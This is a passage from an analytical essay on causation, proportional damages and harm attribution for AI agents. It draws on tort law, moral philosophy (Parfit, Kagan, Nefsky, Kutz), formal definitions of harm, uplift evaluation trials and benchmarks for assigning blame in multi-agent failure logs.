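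The objection is even stronger when error is measured in money. In Case B, with 45 deaths worth $1 million each, a 50% threshold leaves 15 families $1 million short each, a total error of $15 million. The ratio method overpays 30 families by $333,333 each and underpays 15 by $666,667 each, a total error of $20 million. In general, when the probability of causation, p, is below one half, the average error per case, as a share of full damages, is p under the threshold and a larger amount, 2p(1 − p), under the ratio method.

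But the ratio method does better if one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If the seriousness of an error grows with the square of its size, the average seriousness is p under the threshold but only p(1 − p) under the ratio. The ratio method also gets the hospital's total bill right, which the threshold never does, however many patients die. Simons accepts that partial damages produce more errors, but thinks this matters less than careless doctors never being liable to one class of patients.

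This reply is more convincing as an argument about what defendants should pay than about what families should receive. If the aim is only to make the developer bear the cost of 40 deaths, a regulator could collect the same sum as a fine. The families' claim to the money must rest on the fact that each family's loss may be one of the 40, and nobody can find out which losses are.

### How good the statistics have to be

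The scale example assumes that everyone knows the two risks exactly. In practice, somebody would have to estimate them, perhaps by comparing the 2 million consultations with another 2 million with an agent that lacked the fault. Even with samples that large, if the counts were 240 and 200 deaths, a standard 95% confidence interval for the number of extra deaths would run from just below zero to about 80. The best estimate is still 40 awards, but a court that insisted on statistical significance would award nothing.

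A threshold is less sensitive to such errors, because they matter only if they move the estimate across 50%. With proportional damages, every percentage point changes the award, so both sides have a reason to argue over each one. A claim for a sixth of full damages may also cost as much to prove as a claim for the whole.

Simons considers medicine a special case because researchers have measured survival rates for many diseases at each stage. No comparable study could measure how much an overwaxed supermarket floor added to the danger for a teenager running through the shop. Pressman replies that courts should check the data in each case instead of excluding whole areas of law. Good statistics exist for some pesticides and drugs, and courts routinely assess expert evidence.

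Pressman therefore proposes to extend partial damages to all torts, meaning civil wrongs such as negligence. In one case, a contraceptive device had raised a woman's risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease and received no damages. Under Pressman's proposal, she would have received between 23% and 47% of full damages, depending on which estimate the court accepted. The rule would apply to a medical AI agent whether or not the law regarded its developer as a health care provider.

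Treating a hospital differently from a device maker is hard to defend in principle, since the uncertainty is the same. The wide range in that case is a better argument for caution.

### When the probability is above one half

If damages should follow probability, it seems that a defendant who was 54% likely to have caused a death should pay 54% of the damages. American courts that accept loss of chance almost always award the full amount instead. Claimants can therefore recover partial damages when their evidence of causation is weak, without having their damages reduced when it is fairly good.

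Suppose the probability of causation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100% across many cases. Defendants would have caused the harm in about 50 of every 100 cases. An all-or-nothing rule and a fully proportional rule would each make them pay the equivalent of 50 full awards, but the mixed system would make them pay 62.5. Baroness Hale foresaw this problem in *Gregg*.

Applying proportional damages consistently would reduce the awards to families in Case B with the worse delay, where the delay causes 35 of every 65 deaths. The hospital now pays all 65 families in full. Under proportional damages it would pay the equivalent of 35 full awards, so each family would receive 54% of what it now gets.

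Pressman accepts the argument for consistency and calls for partial damages on both sides of the threshold. Simons finds the argument plausible but suspects that the proposal departs too far from the ordinary rule for courts to accept, and reports that no court has officially adopted it. Pressman's position is more coherent, because a rule that uses probability only when it helps the claimant will make defendants as a group pay for more harm than they caused, the opposite of the problem proportional damages were meant to correct.

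### A lawsuit over delayed care

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice allegedly often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

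If Winters can show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the embolism, he doesn't need a special rule about causation. If experts put the chance at 40%, the result could depend on whether the governing law accepts loss of chance. He lives in Florida and sued in California, so either state's law might apply. Neither is among the 24 states that Pressman lists as having adopted the doctrine. Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984), and a California appeal court did so in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). California accepts market-share liability, but that would not help Winters because he knows which company's product he used.

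## The view that taking part can be wrong even if it changes nothing

If damages are proportional to probability, the hospital in Case B pays because its delay may have made the difference. In Case C, everyone knows that the agent's discharge made no difference, but some moral philosophers think the discharge could still have been wrong.

In a 1975 paper, the English philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 villagers eating lunch. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, 100 bandits arrive and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with moral doubts, but notice that each lunch is 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, but each bandit can now claim to have done nobody any noticeable harm.

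The second raid seems just as bad as the first. Glover explained this by counting a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people, which adds up to one lunch. But Glover did not apply this reasoning to harms with a true threshold, such as losing an election, where one vote either tips the result or does nothing. The fish in Case C die at a threshold of two units, so the operator of the agent's plant can accept Glover's reasoning about the beans without accepting that it applies to the fish.

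### Parfit's moral mathematics

The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts the share-of-the-total view as one of the mistakes. Carter's *Dilemmas* explains that on this view, two friends who together save 100 lives each get credit for 50. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a counterexample in which five people save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. Each gets credit for five lives, so on this view none of them should leave to save one other person. Yet if one did leave, the five would save 26 people in total instead of 25.

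Three more of the mistakes are to ignore small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects when an act affects a great many people. A developer would make the first of these mistakes if it dismissed the 0.002 percentage points of risk that its medical agent adds for each of 2 million people.

The remaining mistake is to ignore what several acts do together. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would be fatal. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, because the other shot would have killed the victim anyway. Parfit argued in 1984 that each act was still wrong because it was "one of a set of acts that together harm other people".

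Case C seems to need this principle. But Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference belongs to the harmful set. The group version of the but-for test faced the same problem with the small farm. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Ben Eggleston also argued that the principle commits Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

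Parfit later gave up the principle. His unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) separates what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what a person has reason to believe, and ties blame to the second. If each shooter expected to be the only one, each had reason to believe that the shot would kill, and each is as guilty as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the agreement made the other's shot more likely. If there was no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, the effects of the shots give no ground for blame, though the motives might.

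An operator in Case C who was certain that the other two plants would discharge is in that last position. Parfit allows only a limited criticism of this operator. If there was even a slight chance that another plant would hold back, keeping the valve shut might have saved the fish and could not have harmed them. This argument is straightforward if keeping the valve shut has no drawbacks. Otherwise, the operator has to weigh those drawbacks against the chance of saving the fish.

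### A thousand torturers

Parfit's example of imperceptible effects has 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned one victim's dial up by 1,000 notches, from no pain to agony. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's dial up by one notch, and no victim can feel a one-notch difference.

| | Bad Old Days | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Victims each torturer affects | 1 | 1,000 |
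| Notches per victim from each torturer | 1,000 | 1 |
| Notches each torturer adds in all | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notches each victim receives in all | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Parfit thinks the torturers now act just as wrongly as before, although they may have deserved more blame then if the old method took more brutality. He prefers to explain this by saying that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, and that each torturer adds 1,000 of these tiny increases. Kagan finds this hard to believe, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

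Even if Parfit is right about pain, the explanation doesn't carry over to Case C. In another of Parfit's examples, people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man slightly more to drink until the cart is full, after which another pint only makes it overflow. In Case C, two units of waste are already certain to reach the river, so the agent's unit is like a pint added to the full cart.

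### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan defends a simpler explanation, which is that an act can be wrong because of what it might do. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If customers buy 75 chickens today, each of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered only 50 more if one customer had stayed away. If they buy 67, nobody makes a difference. A customer who doesn't know the total has a one-in-25 chance of affecting 25 chickens:

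1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The expected harm is therefore the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken per customer. Kagan argues that the torture must work similarly. Victims who are asked whether they are in pain answer "no" at the first setting and "yes" at the last, so their answer must change somewhere in between. Since they are reporting how they feel, at least one notch must change how they feel.

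Nefsky disputed this in a 2011 reply to Kagan. One difficulty is that a victim who has to draw a line somewhere might change their answer without feeling any different. Kagan responds that victims may miss a real difference between two neighbouring settings until they compare both with a third, such as no current at all. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* raises a deeper problem because some harms may have no sharp cutoff, in which case there is no fact about whether one contribution played any causal role.

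Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that there are thresholds but argues that a single purchase can be much less likely to trigger one than Kagan's reasoning implies. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each purchase has about a one in 5,000 chance of triggering the 5,000 extra shirts, and so leads on average to about one more shirt. But the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy one is far lower than that, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero. Budolfson argues that waste and slack in the meat industry make an individual's choices similarly unlikely to affect production.

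Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if this is a good reason for one person not to bother, it is an equally good reason for the group. A buffer that absorbs one customer's choice may absorb the choices of thousands. What each person should do would then not conflict with what they should all do. This reply is less useful in Case C, where two operators are enough to save the fish.

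Kagan's approach gives a definite answer in Case C once someone supplies the probabilities. The agent's discharge is decisive only if exactly one of the other plants discharges. If each does so independently with probability q, the chance of that is 2q(1 − q). With fish worth £90,000, the expected loss from opening the valve is:

| Chance that each other plant discharges | Chance that the agent's unit is decisive | Expected loss |
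|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | £45,000 |
| 90% | 18% | £16,200 |
| 99% | 2% | about £1,800 |
| 100% | 0% | £0 |

An operator who opens the valve to save £5,000 does wrong in the first two rows but not in the last two. Kagan accepts this kind of result. A customer who learns from a reliable source that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens today does no harm by buying one. But the same reasoning excuses a torturer who knows that the other 999 will press their buttons, if the last notch is one that nobody can feel. Expected harm explains why it is wrong to gamble with the fish, but not why it would be wrong to join in a harm that is already certain.

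### Doing one's part

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) covers some of those cases. For Kutz, people take part in a collective action when they act intending to do their part in a joint project. Each of them is then accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own contribution mattered. If the three operators in Case C had agreed to discharge their waste on the same day, each would be accountable for the dead fish.

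If the operators acted independently, there was no joint project. Kutz calls the resulting harm unstructured, and this account of complicity doesn't cover it. Much environmental damage is unstructured in this way, since drivers don't set out to pollute the air together.

Nefsky mainly objects that an act that does nothing for a project hardly seems to be part of it. A torturer who presses the button only to earn $50, after checking that it would make nobody's pain worse, may not intend to contribute to the torture at all. A defender of Kutz could say that people also do their part by expressing support. But this would imply that someone who kept their water and held up a friendly banner could have done their part for thirsty men in a desert.

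The criminal law of accomplices suggests a better reply. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that a person can be an accomplice without having causally contributed to the crime, because there is often already more than enough help. It is sufficient that the person's help could have contributed. For example, burglars may turn out not to need their lookout, but the lookout is there in case they do. Similarly, a third plant that joins a plan requiring only two is a backup in case one of the others drops out.

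### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own explanation doesn't depend on a joint project. If the water cart in Parfit's example serves 10,000 men, one pint gives each man an extra drop, which is too little to feel. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that adding a pint can still help, because it can make progress towards relieving the men's thirst without being decisive.

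Some contributions make no progress toward their goal. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) gives the example of two starving hikers who find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. Adding the quarter raises the total to $15.25, which still buys only three. The quarter also wouldn't buy an extra bar if either of the others kept their money.

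Nefsky also distinguishes open cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from closed ones, where it is already settled. If a reliable machine is going to fill the cart anyway, adding a pint doesn't help the men. In Case C, while the other operators are still deciding, the agent's discharge could help to kill the fish, but it can't once two units are certain to reach the river. So the reason to keep the valve shut may disappear before the fish die, even though the agent's waste would still pass the NESS test.

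The title of Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* captures the natural objection. Someone could agree that a pint helps in Nefsky's sense and still ask why that matters if no man will feel any better. Nefsky replies that morality should be able to steer people away from serious harms they could avoid together. That is a good reason to want an explanation of this kind, but a weaker reason to think Nefsky's is correct.

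### A manager, a company and a machine

Only Kutz's account requires an intention to take part. On his account, a plant manager who never spoke to the other operators is not complicit with them, though running the plant with colleagues may make the manager accountable for that plant's discharge. Kagan's and Nefsky's explanations apply to the manager even without that intention, as long as the other plants might have refrained from discharging.

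Applying this view to a company requires deciding whose intention counts. Parfit held that groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so only individuals can deserve blame. On Kutz's account, if three companies agreed to discharge together, the executives who made the plan and the staff who knowingly carried it out would all share responsibility for what the companies did.

An AI agent that opens a valve to meet a production target isn't obviously trying to do its part in anything, and philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Kagan's and Nefsky's explanations don't depend on the agent's intentions, because they concern what the discharge could do to the fish. Both explanations give the people who configure the agent a reason to have it check the river before opening the valve.

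### Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

If the agent's operator is held responsible for the harm to the fish, it might ask to pay less because its plant was only a small part of the cause. Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees.

In 2009, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a measure based on the NESS test. It counts how often each act is the necessary element of a sufficient set, and divides that count by the total for all the acts. In Case C, each plant is necessary in two sets and the total is six, so each plant's share is one third. In a variant, three units of waste are needed to kill the fish, one plant discharges two, and the agent's plant and another discharge one each. The large plant is necessary in three sets and the others in one each, so its share is three fifths, although it released only half of the waste.

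Alex Kaiserman argued in 2017 that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Each operator in Case C would then owe £30,000 of the £90,000, even if the other two were bankrupt. Carolina Sartorio, writing in 2020 about whom soldiers may attack in war, argued that causation doesn't come in degrees, although it seems to. On that view, the large plant was no more a cause of the deaths than the others were, even though it released more waste.

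If Sartorio is right, a court could still divide the £90,000 by fault or by volume of waste. But an operator could not refuse to cover a bankrupt polluter's share by arguing that its own causal contribution to the deaths was only one third.

### Blame and compensation

Parfit warned against treating blame as a fixed quantity to share out, since two murderers don't each deserve half as much blame as one. Each of the three operators in Case C could deserve as much blame as a polluter who killed the fish alone. But total compensation is fixed at the £90,000 that the people who fish there lost, however many operators are to blame.

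A person can also owe compensation without deserving blame. In an example from Kutz, two people go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but may still owe the gardener an apology or help paying for the damage.

In Parfit's example, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment. Parfit thought it didn't matter morally whether either of them had killed the victim, though it would matter a great deal in a lawsuit brought by the victim's family.

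## Compared with what: choosing the baseline

Each of Parfit's two shooters leaves the victim no worse off than the other shot alone would have, but far worse off than if nobody had fired. Similarly, whether an AI agent made things worse has no answer until someone chooses a baseline, which is the situation to compare with the actual outcome. The baseline might be no action at all, the work of a competent human, another AI model, a search engine, or the conduct that the law required.

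### Case A under five baselines

In Case A, the employee deleted 900 of the company's 1,000 records, and the agent's failed repair deleted another 50, leaving 50. The table compares the 50 remaining records with what the company might otherwise have had, using some extra invented numbers.

| What might have happened instead | Records left | Effect of the agent by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a repair | 100 | 50 fewer |
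| Nobody attempts a repair, but the employee's command is still running and deletes the same 50 records | 50 | None |
| A competent technician restores 600 records | 700 | 650 fewer |
| Another company's agent attempts the repair and deletes 80 records | 20 | 30 more |
| The company takes reasonable care and has the agent work on a copy | 100 | 50 fewer |

A buyer choosing between products has good reason to compare the agent with its competitor. But that comparison shouldn't decide compensation, since the company doesn't lose its claim just because it could have bought something worse.

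In a negligence case, the baseline is reasonable care. In Case A this gives the same answer as a baseline of no repair at all, but the two baselines differ when the defendant had a duty to help. If a hospital sends a sick patient home untreated, it has caused no harm compared with doing nothing, but it may have caused a death compared with giving the treatment it owed.

The technician's 650 records include 600 that the agent merely failed to restore. If the company had paid for a competent repair, it could reasonably count those 600 as part of its loss. If it was trying out a free tool, saying that the tool failed to help would be more natural.

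People can also disagree about whether to compare single decisions or whole policies. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. This is a good defence against a charge of carelessness, but it does little to show that the patient wasn't harmed, because a policy that saves more people overall can still lead to one person's death. The hospital in Case B could defend its triage agent the same way, and the same reply would apply.

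### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the baseline an explicit part of the calculation. They compare how well off a person is with how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures the person's welfare. If nobody knows what the default action would have led to, the investigator averages the harm over the possible outcomes, given what is known about the actual case. In Case B, suppose prompt treatment is the default and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The harm to a patient who died after the delay is then one third, the same as the attributable fraction.

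The default can be an action. A doctor's default is to give the standard treatment, so a doctor who should have given it and didn't may well have done harm. A bystander with no duty to the patient does no harm by walking past, because the default in that case is not to treat anyone. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They regard the choice as part of the question, like the choice of a control treatment in a drug trial. That seems right, but it means two people who disagree about the default can't use the formula to settle their disagreement.

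The formula also needs an addition to deal with preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues therefore let the investigator count only the direct effect of Alice's theft, holding fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. In Case A, the same step makes the agent responsible for 50 records even if the employee's command was about to delete them.

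Richens and colleagues don't always take this step. For example, they count the total effect when someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death, and so find no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that an investigator who can choose which effects to count has too much freedom to adjust the result, and that the choice should be based on a principle.

### Comparing with a default level of welfare

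Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their account, an act harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative and that leaves the person below the default level. They use Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause, which lets an investigator hold actual facts fixed. The Beckers and colleagues paper on quantifying harm then gives the amount:

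harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the person's welfare in the actual outcome, u(o′) is their welfare in the alternative outcome, and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result.

In one of their examples, the bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20, but the customer has only $5 and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, because $5 was the most the customer could have given. A customer with $30 who leaves $20 does no harm, although the waiter would have preferred $30.

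In Case A, welfare can be measured by the number of records the company has. Suppose the agent could have made a repair that left 700 records. If the default is all 1,000 records, the harm is 700 − 50 = 650. If the company was entitled to expect only that the agent would not make things worse, the default is 100 and the harm is 50. The default therefore limits how much an agent can be blamed for failing to help.

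Under this account, the investigator can deal with the command the employee had running without separately deciding which effects to count. The command did not in fact delete the 50 records, so the investigator can hold that fact fixed, and the agent's deletions are then a cause of the loss.

The answer still depends on which alternatives the investigator includes. In another of their examples, a driverless car finds a stationary car ahead. The system's rules give a driver ten seconds to take over, but it would hit the stationary car in eight seconds, so it steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured Bob more severely. The manufacturer argues that the only options were to hit the fence or do nothing. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle.

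If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him on either description. But Beckers, Chockler and Halpern call a harm "strict" only if the alternative act would have turned out no worse for the person. The harm is strict on Bob's description but not on the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified. It could help to test in a simulator whether drivers avoid the crash when they get eight seconds' warning.

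### Two drugs that save equally many patients

The two accounts give different numbers for an example that both groups discuss. A disease kills half of the people who have it if they are not treated. A weak drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. 80 of every 100 patients survive with either drug, yet doctors prefer the weak one.

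| Of 100 patients | Weak drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but would have recovered without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered with the other drug | 16 | 16 |
| Die from the drug itself | 0 | 20 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Richens and colleagues compare each drug with the default of no treatment. Everyone who dies after taking the weak drug would also have died without it, so it harms nobody. The strong drug kills 20 patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10.

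Beckers and colleagues compare each choice with all the others and take recovery as the default. Of the 20 patients who die after taking the weak drug, 16 would have been cured by the strong drug, so giving them the weak drug harmed them. The other 4 would have died whatever the doctor did. The strong drug harms all 20 patients it kills. Four of them would have died of the disease if they had received the weak drug or no treatment, but the strong drug killed them first, so under the rule about preemption it is still the cause. Without this rule, each drug would harm 16 patients.

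All these figures assume that a patient's chances of recovering untreated, responding to the weak drug and tolerating the strong one are unrelated. On the first group's count, the strong drug would harm nobody if it killed only people who would have died untreated, and 20 people if it killed only those who would have recovered untreated. As in Case B, the death rates alone can't show which is true.

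Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so should do nothing rather than give the strong drug. This objection applies only to a doctor who tries to minimise harm and ignores benefits. Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the expected benefit to the patient. The strong drug then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor should give the strong drug unless λ is greater than 3.

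A second objection concerns a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the morally correct act. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, an investigator should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much a finding of harm depends on the choice of default.

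Their main criticism of the rival account is that it blames the weak drug for 16 deaths, although it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. Doctors would ordinarily call such a drug less effective for those patients, not harmful. They also describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier will die either way. But if an investigator holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

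In another of their examples, a thief steals money from Bob, and a kind colleague then replaces it. Bob ends up with as much as he started with. If that amount is the default, he isn't below it, so the theft doesn't count as harming him. The same problem would arise if an agent deleted a company's records and a third party paid to recover them.

The number 16 is still useful as the number of lives that doctors who now prescribe the weak drug could save with a test that predicted each patient's response to both drugs. But a doctor without such a test did nothing wrong by choosing the weak drug, so 16 is a bad guide to liability. The number 0 is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the weak drug is dangerous.

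### What a model adds to a search engine

Developers and safety researchers often have to choose a baseline before any harm has happened. To measure how much an AI model would help people do something dangerous, which they call uplift, they run trials in which one group has the model and a control group has other resources, usually the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on practical biology tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical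 task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Their 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices' involvement often seems to have made the results worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone, and for both together.

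Both trials used models from 2025, so their results are probably out of date. The control condition is changing too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that some developers limit control groups to "2023 level online resources" because search engines now include AI. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group from seeing Google's AI summaries. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many thresholds meant to trigger safety measures don't specify whether the comparison group already has AI.

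This omission can hide a large change. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and that each of four successive models raises the figure by 5 percentage points. A developer might dismiss each increase over the previous model as immaterial, but novices using the fourth model are three times as likely to succeed as novices without AI. Comparison with the previous model is useful for deciding whether to release one more model, but a regulator who sees only those comparisons won't see the total increase.

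Amazon researchers fixed a baseline in advance for a study of misuse involving weapons of mass destruction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines material uplift as what a model adds to publicly available research and tools, such as an internet search. The researchers tested a model before its release, and the results informed decisions about safeguards and deployment.

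The study measured how much the model helped people starting from nothing and, separately, people revising their own earlier work. For revisions, it compared each person's first attempt, made without the model, with their second, made with it. No group made a second attempt without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

A deployed model faces a similar choice each time somebody makes a risky request. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic says it includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Any heuristic that gives weight to the difference an answer would make needs a baseline, because an answer that adds little to what a library book contains may add a lot to what this particular user would have found. Whether the model would cause the harm directly is a separate consideration.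 If an agent deletes a database itself, there is no later decision by a human who would share the responsibility, even if another agent would have deleted the database too.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A supplier can always try to choose a baseline in which a competitor supplies the same thing. Suppose a user wants help with a harmful project and three companies' models could each provide it. The company whose model helped argues that if its model had refused, the user would have gone to one of the others.

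Factually, this is often only partly true. If 100 such users were refused, perhaps 70 would find help elsewhere and 30 would give up. The refusals would then prevent 30 of the 100 projects, and might delay the other 70 or make them more expensive.

Even when the claim is entirely true, it may be true only because other companies accept the same argument. One company's refusal stops the user only if the other two also refuse. If each of those two independently refuses 90% of such requests, the chance that both refuse is 81%. If each refuses half, the chance is 25%, and if neither ever refuses, it is zero. So if all three companies rely on the argument, each is right that its own refusal would change nothing, and the user gets help that the three could have withheld together.

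It is fairer to apply the but-for test to the whole group of people who could offer the same excuse. If the harm would have happened even if they had all refused, the excuse has some force. For example, if the instructions are in a published textbook, people could still find them there even if every AI company refused to provide them. Some reporting statutes exclude information that is already public. A model that anyone can download is similar, because its developer can't withdraw the copies people already have. That lowers other companies' responsibility as long as the downloadable model is as good as theirs, but it doesn't excuse the developer who released it.

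The argument can also affect how much a loss is worth. If the employee's command was seconds away from deleting the same 50 records, a court might accept that the agent deleted them but value them at almost nothing, much as it reduces damages for the pedestrian with cancer. That seems fair when the other threat came from the company's own employee, but much less fair when it came from a second supplier's faulty agent. The first supplier would owe almost nothing because the records were about to be deleted anyway, the second would owe nothing because its agent never deleted them, and the company would bear the loss even though both suppliers were careless.

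## Whether an agent's contribution can be reconstructed after an incident

Case A is invented, so we know how many records the employee and the agent each deleted. After a real incident, an investigator has to find this out, often from the logs of several agents that gave each other instructions. To apply any of the tests, the investigator needs a trustworthy record, a definition of the bad outcome, and a way to learn what would have happened if one action had been different. With software, the most direct way is to replay the recorded events with that action removed or changed.

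Who counts as a cause can depend on how the outcome is defined. Suppose the bad outcome in Case A is that fewer than 500 records survive. The agent's failed repair then made no difference, since only 100 would have survived without it. If the bad outcome is instead that fewer than 100 survive, it would not have happened without the repair. The employee's mistake is a but-for cause on either definition, because without it nobody would have attempted a repair.

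### Naming one culprit from a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a standard test of whether a model can read the log of a failed task and identify the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The test uses 184 logs from 127 systems in which AI agents work together. Du and Chen report in *Audita* (2026) that the best early methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

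Later methods are much more accurate. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model maps which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure backwards through the map. On logs from automatically designed systems, the method found the right agent 71.2% of the time and the right step 55.2%. On logs from systems designed by people, the figures were 63.8% and 29.3%. Those logs average 52 steps, compared with nine for the automatically designed systems, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% across all 184 logs.

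Figures for identifying the responsible agent overstate how well methods can reconstruct a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one simple method identified the right agent in about 60% of the longer logs but the right step in only 7%. It often identified the right agent for the wrong reason, which would be little use to a claimant who has to prove a particular breach.

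High scores can also come from flaws in the test. Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers deliberately insert errors into agents' runs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those labels scored at least as well, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. Untrained models, like those Deng and colleagues used, lost at most 9 points, so this criticism affects their result less.

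The definition of a decisive error is a more basic problem. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an error as decisive if correcting that step, and rerunning everything after it, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest is labelled decisive. This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing one error. In Case C, no single correction saves the fish, so no error is decisive. In Case A, the employee's error is labelled decisive even if the bad outcome is defined as fewer than 100 records surviving.

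Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished log, without replaying the run, can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Some newer benchmarks allow replays. For example, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies 220 failed runs along with the working systems that produced them.

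### From signed messages to a verdict

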